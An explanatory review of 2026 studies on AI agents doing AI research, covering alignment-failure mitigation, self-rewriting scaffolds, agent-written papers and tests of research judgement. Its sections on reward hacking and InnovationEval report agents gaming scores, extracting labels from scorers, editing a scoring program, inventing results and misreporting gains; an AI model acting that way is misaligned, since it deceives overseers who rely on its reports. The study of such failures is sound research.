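Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The researchers chose the behaviours and, for each one, a small model that showed it and three to five benchmarks to measure it. They used a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They also barred the agents from training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

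Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed training methods for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The evaluator worked out what fraction of the possible improvement the method achieved on each benchmark $b$,

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

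where the baseline is the score of the model before this training and 1 is a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that achieved 0.6 on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.4, but its geometric mean is $\sqrt[3]{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0} = 0$. An agent therefore had to improve every benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

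For each of the ten failures, the top method improved on the untreated model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke such behaviour in another.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers had to submit each idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs dozens of times. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it somewhat overstates how well their method works. Chen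 and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. Still, being able to try 150 methods is a real advantage, and an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

They also compared 30 runs started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 methods they were no longer exploring more widely than the others. Wen and colleagues had found that separate directions helped, but their agents ran on an older model and worked on a different problem.

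The agents still relied on what people had already discovered. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique that human researchers published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4, though this was a single run. On deception, the best agent and the best human independently chose nearly the same approach, training the model to give the answer it would give without pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model could not learn simply to contradict whatever it read. The agents therefore did not need a new human insight into each failure, but these results are no evidence that they could have succeeded without the existing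 literature.

The methods also made the models worse at following instructions, whichever of the ten failures was treated. For five of the failures, the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general abilities missed these declines because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that model's alignment score on Petri to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This is a striking result for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that same Petri score.

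### Systems that rewrite themselves

In those experiments, the agents improved something other than their own software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps a branching archive of earlier versions to build on. People fixed the language model inside the agent and the two programming tests used to decide which versions to keep. Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the search process also stayed unchanged. The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the other test, and the gains carried over to other language models. The design rests on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at improving itself.

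AIDE2, a system from the company Weco, uses research tasks instead. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code on a set of tasks within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and tests the new version on the same tasks. An agent's grade $G$ is its average score over the $T$ tasks,

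$$G = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T},$$

where $s_1$ is the score of the solution the agent hands in for the first task, and so on. The scores come from data the agent cannot see. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises the grade.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The original agent had always built on its best solution so far and reread its entire history at each step. The final version switches among five strategies and reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks.

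The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat the commercial agent. One benchmark was to improve a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. On that benchmark, the final agent and an earlier version from the same run found the same family of changes on every attempt, while the original and commercial agents found a comparable solution on at most one attempt in three.

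Weco cannot tell which parts of the final agent produce the improvement. One of the agent's new rules was meant to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks. So a company can get a better research method from this loop without anyone understanding why it is better.

But much of the system stayed fixed, including both language models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite. Weco's human-built agent also did the rewriting throughout the main run. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), does not consider today's systems genuine recursive self-improvement, partly because people still decide which part of the code AI should improve.

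Self-improvement can accelerate only if an improved agent is better at making further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by comparing an agent from the middle of the run with the commercial agent, letting each do the rewriting in three runs. The average final grade was 0.780 for the mid-run agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. Three runs are too few to settle the question, and more would have cost too much.

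AIDE2 changed only the software around a language model. Chi and colleagues tested whether agents could improve the algorithms that train models, because a better algorithm could benefit every later model. They gave agents ten research programs, each with a working training algorithm. An agent had four hours to change the code. The researchers then ran the changed code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a measure the agent could not consult. A score of 0.1 meant the new algorithm was as good as the original, and 1 meant a perfect result.

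The average score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts did worse than the original. The scores are low partly because, on several tasks, a score of 1 requires a model that never makes a mistake or predicts every word of a text with certainty, which no human researcher could achieve either. Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 altered only things such as the length of training or the learning rate, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by replacing the objective or the update rule, and averaged 0.226. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes alone don't explain the difference. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8 to 64 percent. This suggests that the agents' preference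 for tuning depends partly on how much reasoning they do.

### Exploiting the score

Agents sometimes raise the score without doing what people wanted, which is called reward hacking. Wen and colleagues saw several kinds, none of which they had predicted. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer, submitting again and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

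Claude Fable 5 mixed real progress with tricks on the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to train a network to classify small pictures with 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on one type of chip. It cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 by training on shrunken pictures first and full-sized ones later. The technique is common in contests with larger pictures, but no public entry in this one had used it. Claude Opus 4.8 had listed the same idea but never tried it, because it wrongly concluded that a leading entry already did something similar.

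Fable also moved preparatory work to before the timer started, resubmitted its code hoping to get a faster machine, and let the chip cool for a minute before each timed run. The contest's timer showed a 22 percent improvement; after people removed the tricks from the best run, 7.6 percent remained. In its notes, Fable called only changes to the training itself "genuine", but it used the tricks anyway, often after receiving an automatic message to keep going.

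Better safeguards can reduce cheating. Chen and colleagues had one AI model check each method's code before training and another look for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method that might score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Weco's Zhengyao Jiang described a fraud-detection task in which a loosely designed interface exposed the test data and an agent leaked it into its solution in 13 ways. A stricter interface reduced the cheating to zero.

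Reward hacking declined during AIDE2's run, although nobody had selected for this. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small routines, then checked whether the gains survived inside a real training program. The original agent cheated in 55 percent of 38 cases and the final one in 32 percent. Weco's commercial agent cheated in 39 percent, only three more cases than the final agent. The final agent also repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test case failed. This helped, but people who rely on a score would want to know that an agent had edited the program that computes it.

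It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. One of Chi and colleagues' tasks was to improve one-shot pruning, which removes a model's least useful weights in a single pass, with no retraining. An agent changed the pruning rule, then added two rounds of retraining, and cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 53.4 to about 13. Chi and colleagues present this as one of the more impressive submissions. Someone who wanted a better small model would agree, but someone who wanted a better pruning rule might feel that the agent had solved a different problem, and the score alone isn't enough to settle which view is right.

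### Choosing what to measure

To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2 percent on a second benchmark for the same failure, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9 percent. Jailbreak benchmarks had a similar problem. A model can score well on a single one by refusing nearly everything, and only a separate check on harmless requests caught the methods that encouraged this.

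So the value of the agents' work depended on people knowing that one benchmark was not enough, even though nobody had to know a remedy. Wen and colleagues expect that finding measures agents can pursue safely will become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and that people will spend less time on ideas and experiments. People may not be very good at finding such measures. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the gains from a given benchmark will generalise before running the experiment, so they recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

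The loop cannot start without a score, so it cannot show whether AI could make this choice. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent cannot work out which hypotheses to consider, or what evidence would settle a question, by improving a score step by step.

Chen and colleagues also propose automating part of this step. Given a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure, a system would write a test that reliably triggers it. A person or another system would still have to read the transcripts first and recognise the model's behaviour as a failure.

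## Experiments in which AI is given an open research question

Many research questions have no score to improve, so somebody has to read the finished work and decide whether it answers the question. Scientists normally do this through peer review. Several developers have therefore submitted papers written by AI to conferences.

### Papers sent to peer review

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, is the best-known system of this kind. It proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes the paper. Its developers described it in *Nature* in 2026. A year earlier, they had submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written each paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that one of the three scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

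The workshop accepted about 70 percent of its submissions, so one success in three is a weak result. Three ordinary submissions would average about two acceptances, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97 percent, if the reviewers judged each independently. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, did better by getting a paper into the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. But people helped to prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

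Peer review is also a noisy measure. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's top conferences, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Since an AI paper costs little to produce, a developer can also submit many and announce only the ones that get in. ResearchArena (May 2026) offers a larger sample of 117 generated papers, none of which reached the standard of a top venue.

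### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that research teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent could not have memorised the answers or looked them up. Each team then graded the agent's result on its own question as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because they had spent months on the problem and knew it better than a conference referee would. They call this method a shadow evaluation.

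One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether developers can break a language model's persona (its stable manner and habits) into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it is given. Without the correct answers for the new data, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

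The original authors wrote the briefs and tried not to hint at promising approaches, but they still supplied a good deal of knowledge. The TabPFN brief explained why existing alarms go off too often, named many of the older methods, and listed four features of these models that a good detector should use. The persona brief specified what the agent should produce, including a test on some behaviour it had not trained for. People had therefore chosen the goal and framed much of the problem. The agents still had to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and recognise when they had enough of it.

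Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, a computer with full web access, $3,000 of model credits, and a separate allowance for renting graphics processors (GPUs). Each could delegate work to subagents and check its spending and the time at any point. One subagent served as a referee and saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

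People stepped in three times, but did not help with the substance of the research. They worked around a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions. They added the sixth day after the agents handed in drafts that their own referee rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. They also asked for a rewrite because the papers were nearly unreadable.

David Africa, an author of the persona paper, gave the agent's version 2 out of 6, a reject, and called its methodological choices "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) with no principle behind the selection. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list, after training the model on text full of such words. Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

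Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. It instead recommended a test based on the model's confidence, but Nguyen thought this test was mostly a copy of published work. The test scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

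Both graders were nonetheless impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in one finding about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to misbehave much more widely. The agent found that a model could learn the style of such answers without the misbehaviour spreading. The agents also handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it.

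### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The first they list is poor judgement about what makes publishable research. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It settled on one after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results, and ignored the other two. Both agents also abandoned good ideas after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. They had started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so each hasty rejection led them to a less interesting one.

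The agents also responded uncreatively when an experiment or a referee exposed a weakness. They mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, whereas a researcher might redesign the experiment or reframe the question. Africa remarked that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents also did not start again. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it began arguing that the detector it had failed to build was impossible, and never changed course. It could have given the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The experiment's design may be partly responsible, because the agents had to deliver a paper and could not simply report that they had made no progress.

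Both agents managed their resources badly and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and don't take into account that they could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

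The fifth failure was that the agents lost track of their instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran to ten pages, one over the limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper unread. Each agent also had one prepaid review from the best outside tool, and one agent never used it.

The agents' referee subagents told them what was wrong with their papers. In about fifteen rounds of review, the referees never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the points that Africa and Nguyen made later. One described the persona agent's traits as "hand-picked". Another objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work, which was almost exactly Nguyen's complaint. But the referees put these points in long lists of minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which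 had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the referees would have recognised a good one.

The persona agent ran a comparison with a rival method and reported the result, even though it overturned the agent's main claim. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent spent nearly all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found and used a dataset with real changes in it, a clear improvement on the earlier run, but its experiments were still too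 small and it contributed nothing new.

Twelve of the study's co-authors forecast the results before seeing any. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30 percent, with individual estimates ranging from under 10 to 95 percent. Ten of the twelve correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid. The co-authors were too pessimistic about the engineering, where nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix. Seven of eleven expected selective reporting, but the log analysis found none.

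Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they are co-authors of the study. Africa noted that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he would leave that remark out of a real review. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. But bias would not easily explain an overlong paper or a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence.

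A more serious gap is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original teams had months and far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same flaws. That is plausible, but a capable person who was new to the topic might also have received a score of 2 after six days.

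### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye avoided the problem of biased graders by choosing a question whose answer they could measure. Their InnovationEval tested whether agents could match a recent human-made training technique. They gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing baseline to beat, but no internet access. The agent had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

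The human-made technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It addresses a weakness in how developers train models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a program tests them, and each answer gets a reward $r$, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In GRPO, a widely used method, every word of answer $i$ then receives the same credit:

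$$A_i = r_i - \text{average reward of the group}.$$

Suppose two answers out of eight pass. The average score is 0.25, so every word of a passing answer gets a credit of 0.75 and every word of a failing answer gets −0.25, including the good ones. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Test programs often give more information than this, such as an error message reporting a division by zero on line 73. SDPO shows the model this feedback and has it reread its own answer. The credit for the word $y_t$ depends on how the feedback changes the model's opinion of that word:

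$$A_t = \log \frac{p(y_t \mid \text{question, feedback, earlier words})}{p(y_t \mid \text{question, earlier words})}.$$

In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. It writes code that counts up to "n + 1", the usual way to include $n$ in that programming language, and is then told that $n$ should be left out. If the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 before the feedback and 0.1 afterwards, the credit is $\log(0.1/0.8)$, or about −2.1. A word whose probability has not changed gets zero, so training corrects the mistake without changing the rest of the code. The model acts as its own teacher, so it doesn't need a stronger one.

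SDPO raised a small model's accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO. It also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated answers.

Neither agent that hadn't seen SDPO came close to matching it. The better of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a method that achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But the method made training much slower, and part of its apparent gain came from changes the task's rules didn't allow. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods Sol already had access to, so it is poor evidence of invention.

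Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all, although the agent reported that it had. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method is run ten times and the scores are normally distributed, the best score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true value by chance. The agents' transcripts show that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

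The write-ups made this hard to spot. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some of its measurements, while Sol left them out. Both agents described unimportant details of their methods at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check everything such an agent produced, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

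This differs sharply from the scrupulous negative results in the persona and TabPFN papers. The difference may be partly due to the tasks. InnovationEval's agents had to raise a metric and could not find an honest way to do it, whereas an agent writing a paper could complete its task by reporting a failure.

SDPO was a demanding standard because it is an idea that worked. Other researchers presumably tried ideas over the same period that failed, and an average human project might not have matched SDPO either. Owen and Bye used only this technique, so an agent that was unlucky here might do better against another. Fable 5 may also have done worse because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

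### Agents that already knew the method

By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Experiments on these models could still test whether having the paper's idea was enough, but not whether AI would think of it.

Knowing about SDPO helped, but no attempt matched the original result, including a run in which Fable 5 received the text of the paper itself. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO and developing its method from that. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

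Fable 5.1's attempt is especially informative because Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that a human team had already shown to work. It may have implemented the method badly. Hübotter and colleagues found that training became much more stable when they made the teacher change more slowly than the student and used a different measure of the distance between the two. An agent that builds only the basic version could easily see it fail and conclude that the method doesn't work. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the same kind of mistake when they dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests, but nobody could be sure that those hypotheses were correct.

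### Knowledge, judgement, execution or scaffold

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents did not fail because they lacked knowledge of the field. They reviewed the literature well and started from hypotheses that experts found sensible, and in the runs with SDPO they were given the central idea. If a lack of knowledge had caused the failures, the results would support the claim that automation depends on human understanding.

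Unwritten knowledge may have mattered, though. Nguyen remarked that, in his experience, the signals the TabPFN agent tried do not work, which the agent spent most of its first day finding out. Africa was not surprised that the persona agent had failed to produce emergent misalignment with a small set of training texts, because he knew it is difficult to produce at all. Such knowledge, which researchers pick up from failed attempts, would have saved the agents time but would not have stopped one of them from treating six failures as proof of impossibility.

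Weak execution explains part of the InnovationEval results but little of the shadow evaluation results. The agents were much better at getting an experiment to run without errors than at getting a new training method to perform as well as it can.

Scaffolds are harder to rule out. Eleven of the twelve forecasters thought a better scaffold would or might rescue a run that failed to produce even an interesting answer. OpenClaw's bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of what it had learned each time, yet the two papers had much the same faults. Better software could enforce a page limit or a minimum period of exploration, but the Codex run suggests that such fixes replace one problem with another, since an agent that could no longer stop early ran out of money. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the logs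 of their pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them addressed the main failures.

The remaining explanation, poor judgement, fits the evidence best. The agents repeatedly misjudged how much a result had shown, which criticisms were fatal and when to give up on an approach. The study's co-authors disagree about why. Some see a lack of creativity, and others think the agents stuck to their early conclusions or reasoned badly.

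Newer models may already do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are quickly getting better at the abilities AI research requires, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues' supporting evidence included a complex board game at which Claude Opus 4.8 and its rivals did not improve, even after 30 attempts with a notepad for recording lessons. That evidence is now out of date. According to Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improve substantially over ten games. An agent that cannot learn from its mistakes in a game with fixed rules is very unlikely to know when to abandon a research project, which is harder.

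The results suggest a fairly modest role for a human supervisor in a laboratory using agents like those in the shadow evaluations. The supervisor would have needed to read the referee's objections, see that one was fatal, and have the agent start over while it still had four days left, but would not have needed to know how to build the TabPFN detector.

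## Tests of whether AI can judge research

The supervisor's job in such a laboratory is to tell good work from bad. If a model could do this reliably, a company could use its judgments to choose among proposals, stop weak projects early and train other models to do better research, without an expert in the field. If no model can, people still have to check the work, and the evaluation ceiling applies to research as it does to purchasing. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a test of this skill called SoundnessBench, warn that research agents without a reliable filter for ideas may pursue flawed methods on a larger scale.

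### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how often models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60 percent of the time.

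Ninety-two pairs make a small test. A model that tossed a coin would average 50 percent, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052,$$

so it would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 tests out of 100. Fable 5 is at the top edge of that range, and the other 18 models are inside it. If 19 models all tossed coins independently, the chance that at least one would come out above the range is $1 - 0.975^{19}$, or about 38 percent. There is some reason to think Fable 5 was not just lucky, since its score rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 at the highest setting, and it improved by the same amount when it had to rate proposals one at a time.

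The test can separate two models only if their scores differ by roughly 14 points or more, so it cannot rank most models. It is better at separating models from people, because the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about two and a half standard errors. These figures somewhat overstate the test's precision, because they are calculated as if the 92 pairs were independent. The pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

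The lowest score, about 41 percent, could have come from coin-tossing, so it is not evidence that any model prefers bad proposals. The 19 models run from Claude Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025, to Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026. None of the models released after Fable 5 scored clearly above chance, so the results give little sign that judgement is improving along with other abilities. AI has done much better at solving problems. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. GPT-6 Astra, which Baig and colleagues did not test, got 98 percent of them right.

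Some of the models' errors on *TASTE* look fixable. Everyone was instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers. Swapping the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

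The researchers were not very good at this either. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53 percent of the time, little more than chance, and discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68 percent only when they had discussed the proposals and also felt strongly confident. The human score of 77 percent therefore applies to cases that one of the experts found easy. Because researchers agreed so little on ordinary pairs, a company that let Fable 5 make such choices might lose less than the 17-point gap suggests. Opus 4.6 had also already filtered the proposals several times, which probably removed many of the weak ones that a model could have spotted.

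### Predicting results

Researchers can test a model's judgment without relying on expert opinion by asking it to predict the results of experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right 64 percent of the time on ideas in language processing, compared with 49 percent for human experts. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, did no better than chance. A model could thus learn from past results to predict outcomes better than the experts did, without anyone explaining to it why some methods work.

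Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked for exact scores instead. They showed models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments in AI research, along with the earlier experiments from the same project and their results. To compare projects with different scales, they divided each error by the size of the usual change from one experiment to the next:

$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between earlier scores}}.$$

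A forecast's error is the size of its miss divided by how much the project's scores have been moving, so a model that misses by one point when scores have been moving by four has an error of 0.25. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster could not get below about 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time someone runs it. Models have closed half of the gap between those two figures. This is useful because a laboratory can skip an experiment when it already knows the result, but somebody still has to run many experiments.

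Jaffe and Sherburn's main test let models learn from results as they worked. On eight research problems, the model being tested described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding model and a limit of 40 hours on one chip. At least two experts attempted each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the best expert attempt to reach an equal score, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

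This is much stronger evidence of judgement than *TASTE* provides, and it seems to contradict *TASTE*. But the models in *TasteVal* could see a reliable score after each experiment, so a bad choice used up some chip time and they could then try something else. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four of the problems, so the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12, slightly ahead of the experts, to 0.54, behind them. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts never tried the harder version, so nobody knows how far their results would have fallen.

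The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The two groups differed less clearly in originality. None of the 540 model submissions sampled contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

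### Reviewing finished papers

Automated reviewers are another way to replace the expert. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the 117 ResearchArena papers, first tested an existing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, on 200 human-written submissions to the ICLR conference. ICLR had accepted half of them. On a ten-point scale, human referees had scored the accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones. The automated reviewer scored them 0.25 points higher. Judging by its comments, it would have accepted 76 percent of the accepted papers, but also 52 percent of the rejected ones.

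ICLR accepts about 32 percent of its submissions. Out of 1,000 submissions, the tool would approve 243 of the 320 that ICLR accepts and 354 of the 680 it rejects. Only 41 percent of the approved papers would be ones that ICLR accepted, slightly better than the 32 percent expected from choosing at random. The comparison slightly favors the human referees, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted, and a second committee would also have disagreed with many of those decisions.

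The tool reads only the manuscript, and it gave papers by Claude Code, an agent running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45, slightly above the average human submission. Zhang and colleagues then had AI agents review all 117 papers with access to the code, logs and results. The average score fell by 0.85 for Claude Code and by 0.42 for Codex, which ran GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues also inspected every paper themselves. In 31 percent of Claude Code's papers and 77 percent of those by a third agent, Kimi Code, reported results did not match the files the agent had produced. The same was true of only 5 percent of Codex's papers, though many of its experiments were too small to show much. A careful reader of the manuscript could notice that an experiment was small but could not detect an invented number.

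The reviewers that saw the files were the same three agents that wrote the papers, so the lower scores are no evidence that only people can catch such faults. They also had different instructions from the Stanford tool, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from seeing the code. Still, a company can easily give a reviewer the files, and comparing a table with a results file requires little knowledge of the field. Deciding which of a paper's faults is fatal is harder, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at that even when their own referees had listed the right objections.

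### What the labels measure

A model that disagrees with the experts may be right. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions and traced 17 percent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 6 percent to confusing text, and 9 percent to someone not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably resolve most of these disagreements.

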